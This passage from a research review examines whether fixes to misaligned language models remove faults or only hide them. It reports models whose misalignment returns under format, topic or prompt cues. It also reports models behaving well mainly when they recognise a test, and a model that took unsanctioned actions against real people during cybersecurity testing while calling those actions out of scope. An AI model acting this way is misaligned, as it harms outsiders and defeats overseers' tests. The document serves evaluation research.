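| Correct answers to the questions that had bad ones | 2.4% | 75 |

General chat accounted for about half of the reduction in misalignment, although nobody had chosen it to correct anything. The correct medical answers accounted for the rest, and it made almost no difference which questions they answered.

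The last column is the best evidence in any of these studies that a correction unblocked an ability the model still had. Training on 1,712 general conversations raised the quality of medical answers by 38 points. Those conversations can't have taught the model that much medicine, so its medical knowledge must have survived. That is not very surprising here, because Epifano caused the damage with a tiny adapter on one layer and left the original weights unchanged. Heavier training might destroy knowledge as well as block it.

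Epifano also describes a 2026 study by Tagade and colleagues, who reversed emergent misalignment with multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, and by training a model to recognise its own writing. Neither method teaches good conduct. They found that the model's abilities recovered along with its behaviour, which again suggests that the bad training had interfered with something the model still had.

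Rao and colleagues first saw quick realignment after only 40 examples, but they doubted the result because their safe financial answers were much longer than the reckless ones. When they matched the lengths, the clearest change was that a second round of bad training, which realigned models had previously resisted, now made them misaligned again. Small corrections can therefore work for reasons unrelated to their content, so a tester should match the examples for length as well as number.

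None of this shows that the fault is gone. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), some of it reappeared under a coding prompt even after 10,000 benign examples.

### Teaching refusal from nothing

None of these studies took a model that had never learned to refuse and fine-tuned it on the same 10 or 50 safety examples. Qi and colleagues made the equivalent comparison for the apology, and the result removed most of the support for the inference.

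This gap matters more for the smallest correction so far. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Safety at One Shot*, report that a single safety example fully restored safety in five models after harmful fine-tuning, however many harmful examples had caused the damage. They explain this by showing that the weight changes that safety training calls for lie along only a few directions. That would make refusal easy to restore, but it might also make refusal equally easy to teach for the first time. The number of examples also understates the size of a correction, because a model can train on one example several times, and each pass can change billions of weights.

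A developer could run the missing comparison by training a base model to follow instructions, using examples that contain no refusals. They would then give safety training to one copy but not to another. Next, they would train both copies on the same 5,000 harmless instructions, then on the same safety examples, a few at a time. Suppose the first copy needs 50 safety examples to refuse reliably. If the second needs 500, some effect of the earlier safety training must have survived. If the second also needs 50, the first copy's quick recovery is not evidence that anything survived. The tests should also include harmless requests, to detect a model that refuses everything.

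Even the second copy would have learned something about refusal in pretraining, since the text would have included people declining to help with things. The comparison could therefore show that safety training had a lasting effect, but not that a model without safety training lacks the capacity to refuse. If internal repair requires the original mechanism to work again, we would need to show that an effect of safety training survived and that the restored refusals use it. What the model learned in pretraining may be enough if the restored behaviour only has to draw on the model's own capacity.

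## Whether the fault was removed or only hidden

A model can behave well again and still have the fault. Suppose the bank's developer trains the reckless assistant on sound letters, and it then gives good advice in every check. Months later, an employee pastes a customer's question into the old letters' template, and the assistant tells the customer to borrow against the house and buy one company's shares. The checks missed the fault because none of them used the template.

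Dubiński and colleagues, in *Conditional misalignment*, use that name for broad bad behaviour that appears only when a prompt shares some feature with the bad training data. In April 2026 they tested three common remedies for emergent misalignment:

- mixing the bad examples with good ones in the same training run
- training on good examples after the bad ones
- adding a prompt to the bad examples that presents the bad behaviour as requested or permitted

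Only the second is a correction in the full sense, because the other two try to prevent the damage. All three can produce a model that passes the usual tests, but some of the fault may remain in it.

### A cue in the format

The researchers mixed Betley and colleagues' insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixture. They asked each model the same eight open-ended questions as before, none about code. In a second version of the test, they added a standing instruction to fill in a template and give the answer as a Python string. The table shows how often the answers were misaligned.

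| Model | Insecure code in the mixture | Ordinary format | Coding format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code, the other 10% made GPT-4o's ordinary answers look sound. Cutting the insecure share from 90% to 20% lowered its rate of bad answers in the coding format by less than three percentage points. A developer who checked only the ordinary answers would have seen no reason to remove more of the insecure code.

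The cue that brings out a hidden fault can also be a topic. The researchers trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which contained a poisonous ingredient, and all the poisonous ones were for fish dishes. The model gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions, one of which came from a user bored on a road trip. When the user was bored on a fishing trip instead, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on a test of truthfulness, so that test would not have exposed the fault either.

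These results weaken at least the simplest form of the view that restored behaviour is enough, because behaviour on the usual tests was almost perfect. A defender of this view can again ask for a wider range of tests, but these researchers knew which tests to add because they had chosen the bad data. Someone who downloads a corrected model may not know what its bad examples were about, and Dubiński and colleagues doubt that anyone could search every possible cue. The defender therefore needs to know the model's history or have a way to find cues by examining the model's internals.

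### What 10,000 good examples left behind

For the second remedy, the researchers first fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 good conversations. After 10,000, the model gave almost no misaligned answers in the ordinary format, but in the coding format it gave them 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often. These answers came mainly from two of the eight questions. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers.

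The remaining fault is small. The researchers trained three copies of the model and took 100 answers to each question, so 0.41% is roughly ten answers out of 2,400, and the tenfold difference is between about ten answers and one. In earlier tests of GPT-4o trained on insecure code alone, coding cues raised the misaligned rate from 20% to 65%. The prompts in the two sets of tests may not match exactly, but the good conversations seem to have removed nearly all of the fault in the coding format too. The researchers found a similar remainder with a different set of good examples and in another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, so it is less likely to be due to chance.

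They suggest that a model can fit bad examples by becoming more inclined to behave badly either everywhere or only in contexts that resemble the examples. Good conversations work directly against the general inclination, but they may have less effect on the narrower one because they look unlike coding tasks. This fits OpenAI's earlier finding that a model corrected with secure code returned to insecure code less often than one corrected with health advice. If the explanation is right, the bank's developer should put some of the sound advice into the old letter template.

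The corrected model meets the requirement that repair must outlast the correction, yet a fault remains. A defender of the requirement can reply that good behaviour never fully returned in the coding format, so there was nothing there to last. The developer would then have repaired the model's ordinary answers but not its answers in that format. This position is consistent, but it means that a claim of repair must name the contexts it covers.

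The context that training leaves uncovered may be a large one. Dubiński and colleagues describe work at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues, who used chat-like prompts to give safety training to models that had learned to cheat on their tasks. Misalignment disappeared from the chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent. An employee could expose a fault like that without happening to use an old template.

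### Prompts that excuse the bad examples

The third remedy, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every bad training example. The bad answers then follow the instruction, so training on them should do less to change how the model behaves without it. The developer leaves the instruction out when people use the model. Anthropic has begun to use the technique in training its Claude models.

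Inoculation prompting reverses the withdrawal test. The model behaves well once the prompt is removed, so the tester has to put the prompt back to find out what the model learned.

Betley and colleagues found no broad misalignment in models trained on insecure code that users had requested for teaching, but this kind of test can reveal some. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same examples and then wrapped the eight questions in text about preparing materials for a class. The rate of misaligned answers rose from nearly zero to 7.1%, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wrapping. GPT-4o reached only 0.3%, so the effect depends on the model.

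Another experiment trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched details of Adolf Hitler's life, such as a favourite composer, placed among 3,000 harmless examples. The questions for those 90 answers all asked for an unusual format. When later questions asked for that format, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of replies. Adding the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training kept the rate at 1% or less in seven of ten models when they were tested without the prompt. But when the researchers restored the prompt, the rate was close to 100%, far higher than after training without it.

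Other prompts brought the character back too, including "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which has the opposite meaning. With one prompt about being funny, some of the ten models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so in 90% of replies. A different training prompt suppressed the character in every model, and only prompts very similar to that one brought it back. A developer can't assume that a trigger will look dangerous, or that two training prompts that seem equally good will make the unwanted behaviour equally hard to bring back.

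*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that a prompt revives more of the suppressed behaviour when the activations it produces are closer to those the training prompt produces. Similarity in activations predicts a trigger's strength better than similarity in wording does. A developer who knows the training prompt could use this to decide which prompts to test first, but an outsider who doesn't know it can't make this comparison.

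Some kinds of training leave less hidden misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When another model had written the training answers, restoring the prompt made 21.6% of GPT-4.1's answers to the eight questions misaligned. When GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, the figure was 11.6%, and prompts with a similar or opposite meaning had no effect. Training on a model's own answers also helped with DeepSeek-V3.1, but not with Qwen3-32B.

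Including written reasoning in the training examples also lowered DeepSeek-V3.1's rate under the restored prompt, from 18.4% to 3.1%. The researchers suggest that the reasoning provides a fuller excuse for the bad answer than the prompt does, for example that the user wants a wrong one. But training on the same answers with the reasoning deleted still lowered the rate to 6.3%, so the reasoning itself can explain only a small part of the drop.

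All these experiments used fairly small fine-tuning runs and no reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own attempts and training strengthens the ones that score well. Developers use reinforcement learning heavily, and MacDiarmid and colleagues found that inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in that setting. But they tested without the training prompt, so their result doesn't show how much misalignment would have returned if the prompt had been present.

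### Looking inside with the prompt on and off

If inoculation works by excusing the bad answers, the model may never learn to be broadly bad. It might instead learn to be broadly bad but act that way only when the prompt is present. Both possibilities can produce the same answers, so a replication posted on a forum in August 2026 also examined activations.

The study fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-14B on bad medical advice with different training prompts. The prompts were the malicious instruction, neutral facts such as that Iceland has no mosquitoes, and many paraphrases of the malicious instruction. After training without a prompt, 37.4% of the model's answers to questions unrelated to medicine were misaligned. Training with the malicious instruction cut this to 3.6%, level with the original model, and training with the neutral facts cut it to 14.3%.

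The author registered two of the analyses before training any model. The first tested whether a prompt that describes the bad behaviour leaves less misalignment inside the model than a neutral prompt that improves its answers equally. The estimated difference was close to zero, which counts against the idea that the prompt reduces misalignment by excusing the behaviour. But the estimate rests on only three kinds of prompt, only one of them neutral.

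The second registered analysis restored the training prompts, tried prompts with the opposite meaning, and gave the same prompts to the original model as a control.

| Prompt during training | Prompt during the test | Misaligned, trained model | Misaligned, original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | The same | 36.8% | 39.7% |
| Malicious instruction | Opposite meaning | 0.0% | 0.0% |
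| Neutral facts | The same | 22.6% | 0.2% |
| Neutral facts | Opposite meaning | 22.9% | 0.0% |

The last column shows that the instruction in the first row makes the original model misbehave just as often, so that row is no evidence of a hidden fault coming back. The neutral facts do reveal a fault, because they have almost no effect on a model that never had the bad training.

The author added two further analyses after seeing these data, so they deserve more caution, although both had controls. One tested five factual statements, on subjects such as the Sahara and Venus, that had appeared in no model's training. With these statements, the model trained with neutral facts gave misaligned answers between 17.3% and 24.5% of the time, and the original model gave none. An instruction to use complete sentences left the rate at 0.3%. The model may therefore respond to any statement of fact, though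 one instruction is weak evidence for that. Such a trigger would be a practical problem, because companies routinely put facts such as today's date into standing instructions.

The other late analysis measured how far each model's activations lay along a direction linked to misalignment, on a scale where 0 is the misaligned model and 1 is a model trained on correct medical advice. With no prompt, the three inoculated models scored between 1.3 and 1.8, so their activations looked aligned. With their training prompts restored, they scored between 0.50 and 0.53, about halfway between the two reference models. The experiment covers one small model, one dataset and a tiny adapter, and nobody has shown that larger models behave the same way.

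This is a problem for the view that the original mechanism must work again. Its defenders look inside a model because behaviour can be misleading, but here an internal measurement taken without the prompt was misleading in the same way. The model may well have had both the original mechanism, which worked whenever the prompt was absent, and a harmful one that the prompt switched on. A defender can require the original mechanism to be in control in every context where it used to be, but the developer would then have to repeat the internal measurements under many prompts and know roughly which ones to try.

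### Good behaviour during a test

A fault can also stay hidden because a model behaves differently during tests. In July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing models' cybersecurity skills, some of the models acted against real people who were not involved in the tests. AISI (2026) reports that this caused no real-world harm. The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the model's 43 runs.

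In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation, adding up to 16 facts that indicated the person concerned was real and unconnected with the test. After about four, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope. It still continued in every run with all 16 facts, so a tester who had only asked it questions would have missed the fault.

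The researchers then built 100 simulated scenarios of the same kind and ran them on eight models. Mythos 5 took the most serious unsanctioned action in 60% of runs. A later version, Mythos 5.1, did so in 0.3%, and the newer Opus 5.5 never did.

The rate fell sharply in the newer models, but they also wrote much more often in their reasoning that the task might be a test of alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Better training may have made the newer models less willing to harm outsiders, or better at noticing tests in which doing so would count against them. Either change would lower the measured rate, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute the fall to better alignment.

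A simple calculation shows how much recognition would have to explain. Suppose Mythos 5.1 never takes the action when it recognises a test, and otherwise takes it as often as Mythos 5 did:

measured rate = 60% × share of tests it does not recognise

For recognition alone to bring the rate down to 0.3%, the model would have to recognise more than 99% of the tests. If it recognised 80%, the rate would still be 12%, so something else must have improved. But a model's written reasoning may not record every test it recognises, so the share researchers can count is only a rough guide to the true share.

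The models' stated reasons suggest a real improvement. When Mythos 5 stopped short, it mostly cited practical obstacles in its reasoning, while the newer models mostly reasoned that the action was harmful or outside the task. However, a model that suspected an alignment test might give the same reasons as the newer models. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the change came from training or from the models recognising the test.

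Testers could tell Mythos 5 in advance that the scenario is a test of alignment. If its rate stayed near 60%, recognising the test would be a poor explanation for the newer models' good results. If the rate fell almost to zero, recognition could explain those results, though the newer models might react differently. Testers could also make the scenarios realistic enough that the newer models rarely suspect a test, and see whether their good behaviour continues.

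A model that recognises a test may also behave worse than it would in ordinary use if it treats nobody in the scenario as real. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results its tools returned were fabricated, and took the most serious action in 32%. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to take such behaviour seriously, because in the July incident Mythos 5 described real people as simulated.

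If recognition explains the newer models' behaviour, the test works like the device that cuts the current whenever someone touches the wire. The good behaviour lasts only as long as the test, so it counts as supported restoration on the view that repair must outlast the correction. But a test can't show how the models behave when they aren't being tested. A defender of this view can answer that the requirement is still right, and that developers should consult records of ordinary use to check whether it is met. Those records would also help someone who thinks restored behaviour is enough. They are less useful for rare and serious actions, because the evidence would come only after someone had been hurt.

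Evidence of self-recovery has the same weakness. An agent may correct its own mistake during a test without help, but something in the scenario may have indicated that people were watching. Those who treat self-recovery as evidence of internal repair can count such a sign as a kind of outside help and try to exclude it, as they would a supervisor's hint.

Hidden faults weaken the view that the corrector is part of the system more than they weaken any other view. If a model behaves well only because it is being tested, its overseer will see good behaviour and stop correcting it, so the larger system can no longer find the fault. Defenders of this view can point out that the larger system did work in July, when the institute identified the incident, investigated it and tightened its own security. But the institute found that fault only after the model had acted against people outside the test.

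## What tests can establish, with a worked example

An assistant that passes every test described so far may still behave badly after its next update. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, prove that no amount of questioning can rule this out. They call a model aligned if it never gives an answer from a list of forbidden answers, and robustly aligned if this remains true after one further training step on a given set of examples. A tester who could ask a fixed model every possible question would learn whether it is aligned, but could not certify that it is robustly aligned. Under mild conditions, the theorem holds for any list of forbidden answers and any set of training examples, including harmless examples unrelated to the list.

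The proof relies on the fact that two networks can compute the same function with different weights. Training acts on the weights, so the same update can affect the two networks differently. A tiny constructed network shows how. It multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, so weights of 1 and 1 give the same answers as weights of 10 and 0.1. Suppose a developer trains both versions for one step to answer 2 when the input is 1. With a common training rule and a step size of 0.1, each weight changes by:

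0.1 × (2 − current answer) × the other weight

| Weights before | Answer to 1 before | Weights after | Answer to 1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1.1 and 1.1 | 1.21 |
| 10 and 0.1 | 1 | 10.01 and 1.1 | 11.01 |

No question asked before the update could have distinguished the two versions.

The theorem shows that such models exist, not that they are common. Bakman and colleagues deliberately built fragile versions of two open models, and they don't claim that ordinary training often produces them. Their fragile Llama 3.2 3B answered 95.4% of a set of harmful requests safely. After one training step on 32 harmless, general-purpose examples, it answered only 8.5% safely, while the original model's rate went from 97.5% to 97.3%. Unlike the networks in the proof, these fragile models don't match their originals on every possible question, so wider questioning might have exposed them.

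Besides questioning a model, a developer who has its weights can apply a planned update to a copy and test the result. The test has to use the update they intend to make. After one training step on mathematics problems instead, the fragile Llama still answered 92.3% of the requests safely, so a developer who tried only that update would have missed its fragility.

### Observing and intervening

A model can also be close to bad behaviour without any update. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) altered three small open models that normally refuse harmful requests, then compared each with its original. They first ran static tests, which observe a model without changing it. The altered models were at least as safe as the originals on direct harmful requests, and a classifier that read the models' activations could not distinguish the altered models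 from the originals. Jailbreak success rates differed, but in no consistent direction. The altered Llama was easier to jailbreak than its original, while the altered Gemma was harder.

For each harmful request, the researchers then added a small change to the activations at one middle layer, chosen to make the model comply. They also fine-tuned the models on harmful examples and counted the training steps until a model complied with 80% of requests.

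| Model | Complied under a small push, original | Complied under a small push, altered | Steps to 80%, original | Steps to 80%, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3% | 54% | 10 | 5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 9% | 86% | 16.7 | 5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 48% | 82% | 25 | 5 |

Random pushes of the same size produced compliance on at most 12% of prompts, so the direction of the push mattered. The researchers checked the fine-tuned models only every five steps, so the altered ones may have given way even sooner.

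Jiang and colleagues use the term "audit gap" for the difference between what static tests certify and what an intervention reveals. Someone testing for repair therefore has to intervene as well as observe, and also needs the original model for comparison. The unaltered Qwen complied on 48% of prompts, almost as many as the altered Gemma (54%), so a tester who saw only one of these figures could hardly have told whether that model had been altered.

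Like the theorem, this result shows what is possible. The researchers found no large effect when they ran the same tests on four released models with safety training. The clearest sign of an effect was in Qwen2.5-7B, which complied on 16 of 60 prompts under a push in the harmful direction and on 8 under a random push.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares the problem to two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. They look and weigh the same, and only a magnet distinguishes them. But an intervention also supports only a limited claim. If changing some activations makes a model refuse, the tester has shown that this change affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that those activations are the model's refusal mechanism or that the effect would hold against a new kind of jailbreak.

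Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, use "audit gap" in another sense, for the difference between the access to models that regulations presume and the access independent testers have. In their view, behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability or that its bias stays within certain limits, but cannot show that it has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one leaves the same record as a model without one. A claim of repair often resembles the claim that a model has no hidden objective, since it asserts that a fault is gone.

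### Four corrected models

In this constructed example, the bank runs four copies of its assistant, A to D, as agents that keep notes between tasks. Fine-tuning on reckless letters raises the rate of bad answers from 2% to 30% in all four. The developer corrects A with a standing instruction and corrects B, C and D by fine-tuning them on three different sets of sound letters. All four then give bad answers 3% of the time. A fifth copy, which the developer leaves uncorrected, stays at 30%.

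A tester removes A's instruction and questions B, C and D using the template of the old letters. C and D do well, so the tester damages them again by planting false notes that recommend reckless loans. The tester then leaves both alone for 200 tasks.

| Rate of bad answers | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before damage | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| After damage | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| After correction | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% |
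| With the instruction removed | 29% | – | – | – |
| On prompts resembling the damaging letters | – | 24% | 4% | 4% |
| Just after the false notes | – | – | 30% | 30% |
| 200 tasks later, without help | – | – | 30% | 6% |

If each rate comes from 1,000 answers, the difference between 3% and 4% could easily be due to chance. The difference between D's 3% before the false notes and 6% afterwards is probably real, so D has undone most, but not all, of the new damage.

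B is a case of conditional misalignment. The real model most like D is the Llama model that McKenzie and colleagues steered off topic, though it improved far fewer of its answers than D does.

The five views classify the four assistants differently.

| View | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restored behaviour is enough | Repaired while the instruction stays | Repaired only if nobody uses the old template | Repaired | Repaired |
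| Repair must outlast the correction | Not repaired | Repaired on ordinary prompts only | Repaired, unless further training undoes it | Repaired, unless further training undoes it |
| The original mechanism must work again | Not repaired, since the old process needed no instruction | Not repaired in the old template; elsewhere, internal measurements needed | Internal measurements needed | Internal measurements needed |
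| The system must do the repairing itself | Not repaired | Not repaired | Not repaired | Repaired itself after the false notes, but not after the reckless letters |
| The corrector is part of the system | Repaired, if the system includes the instruction | Not repaired until the developer fixes the remaining fault | Repaired, if the system includes the developer | Repaired, if the system includes the developer |

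C and D give the same answers until someone plants the false notes, and C then fails to recover. On the view that restored behaviour is enough, this failure matters only if customers or employees could plant such notes in ordinary use. If they could, the situations in which C has to behave well should include ones with planted notes.

C's failure also doesn't show that its correction was poor, because the assistant might have stayed at 30% after the same false notes even before it saw the reckless letters. The tester should therefore plant the notes in a copy saved before the original damage. If that copy doesn't recover either, C hasn't lost any ability to recover, and D has gained one that the original assistant lacked.

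D has shown that it can recover from false notes, but this doesn't establish that it could recover from more fine-tuning on reckless letters, which would change its weights. The tester should also read the record of the 200 tasks to check that nobody deleted the notes for D.

The rates can't show whether C and D use the original mechanism. To find out, the developer would have to compare the internal workings of C and D with those of the saved copy, for example by ablation. The rates for B already show that something other than the original mechanism controls its answers in the old template.

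### The order of the tests

The developer should run the tests in the order below. The early tests need few resources and leave the system unchanged, and their results help the developer interpret the later ones.

| Test | What a good result rules out | Main confound |
|---|---|---|
| Matched controls | The behaviour would have returned anyway, or after any interference | The control differs in more than the correction |
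| Withdrawal | The behaviour lasts only while the correction acts | Stopping the correction can cause trouble of its own |
| Changed contexts | The fault survives in the contexts tested | The model may recognise the test |
| Internal disturbance | A small push of the kind tested can overturn the behaviour | The push may create a state the model never enters by itself |
| Challenge | The system gives way to fresh damage more easily than a sound one, or cannot return from it | Earlier training can change how fast fresh damage takes hold |

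Matched controls come first because every later result needs a comparison. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's reinforcement-learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as honesty and openness to correction. They also trained a baseline model on ordinary data alone, using the same amount of computation. The first model did better than the baseline on 44 of 53 alignment tests that the researchers had not built for this training.

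The gain could have come from the new conversations or from what the training rewarded in them. The researchers therefore trained a third model on the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness. It showed no significant gain on any of ten representative tests, while the model with the real reward improved significantly on seven. The conversations alone therefore cannot explain the gain.

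A sham correction is useful only if it does nothing by itself. For example, a tester who used the fixed apology from the experiment by Guo and colleagues as a sham would underestimate the real correction's effect, because the apology alone restored much of the model's refusal. It is therefore safer to include an uncorrected copy as well. For an agent in the middle of a task, both controls should start at the same point as the corrected run.

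The tester withdraws the correction next, because it would affect every later result if it were still acting. A's good behaviour, for example, disappears once its instruction is removed, which leaves none to test in other contexts. The tester should allow for any harm that the withdrawal itself causes, as doctors do when a patient stops taking a drug.

Testing in changed contexts needs only new prompts, but the model may notice that it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute asked two Claude models, after each interaction, whether they had been in a test. Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%, yet unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3% of interactions. A developer who counted only those mentions would have concluded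 that the newer model recognised fewer tests.

Donnelly and colleagues then checked whether a model's activations reveal what its reasoning leaves out. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add a section sign (§) to its answer whenever it thought a prompt was a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They tried three families of methods for predicting the sign from the model's earlier activations, and none worked reliably. However, the sign is an imperfect indicator of whether the model thought it was being tested. When the prompt stated that the interaction was an evaluation, the model added the sign to 94.3% of its answers on one set of harmful requests, but to only 6.3% on a set of harmful agent tasks. Some of the failed predictions may therefore reflect errors in the sign rather than in the methods.

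A tester also needs to specify what kind of recognition a test guards against. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can otherwise mislead.

One partial remedy is to use prompts from real users. Jagadeesh and colleagues used such prompts in 16 of their 53 tests, and their model beat the baseline on 14 of those 16. The average gain on the 16 was 3.6 percentage points, compared with 9.1 across all 53. The smaller gain could mean that the model recognised some of the artificial tests, but the two groups of tests also measure different things.

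Internal disturbance leaves the weights unchanged, but it may put the model in a state that no ordinary text would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a circle. Suppose all of a model's normal states lie within a distance *r* of a centre. One state lies *r* to the right of the centre and another lies *r* above it. If a tester combines the horizontal position of the first with the vertical position of the second, the new state lies *r*√2 from the centre, about 41% beyond the normal limit. Such a state can be harmless, but it can also activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use.

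An intervention may produce the expected answer for the wrong reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways stayed inactive on every ordinary prompt in the study, so Liu and Chen could tell which interventions depended on them. They scored methods for detecting those interventions on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One method measured how far the disturbed state lay from the nearest normal states. On sentences that called for "he" or "she", it scored between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than chance.

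Their own method restricts the later neurons to their normal ranges and measures how much of the model's decision disappears. It scored at least 0.82 when the pathway pushed individual neurons outside those ranges. When every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal, no version of the method was reliable across models. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal ranges, but that check cannot rule out abnormal combinations.

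How much a hidden pathway matters depends on the claim. It could invalidate a result meant to show that C uses its original mechanism again. But if the developer wants to know whether someone with access to the model could push it into harmful behaviour, an unusual route to that behaviour is still a danger.

Challenge tests come last because they may alter the system permanently. Earlier training can affect their results. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that models adapt faster to material like that in an earlier stage of training, even when the models compared start from a matched state. A few steps of malicious training can therefore bring back misalignment that a developer had corrected. If C quickly becomes reckless again when trained on the old letters, it may be relearning them rather than showing a general weakness. The tester can check by training a second copy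 of C on different reckless letters, and by training copies of the original on each set.

Rao and colleagues found that a difference in length between the good and bad answers can mislead in the other direction, making a realigned model seem to resist new damage.

A challenge without a matched control is hard to interpret. When Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned their model on bad medical advice, its scores on three broader alignment tests fell by an average of about 0.10, compared with about 0.36 for a comparison model. However, the comparison model had received no reinforcement learning, so the researchers could not tell whether the special rewards or reinforcement learning in general accounted for the smaller drop.

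The test that challenged the model with prompts had a better control. A prompt that called for careless medical advice lowered the baseline model's average score from 0.395 to 0.144, but lowered the new model's only from 0.455 to 0.336. As a control, a prompt that called for careful advice raised both models' scores by about 0.09, so the new model still responded to helpful guidance and wasn't simply ignoring all such prompts. A developer should include a check like this, because a system that resists all pressure would also resist correction.

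Repeated challenges can degrade a system. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, damaged and corrected Llama 3.1 five times. With each round, the damage tended to leave the model less unsafe than the round before, but the corrections also left it less safe, and its general abilities declined slightly. A tester who ran several challenges on the same copy could mistake this decline for a weakness in the original repair. Starting each challenge from a saved copy avoids the problem. An agent whose notes and tools are spread across live systems may be hard to copy, so its developer may get only one challenge unaffected by earlier ones.
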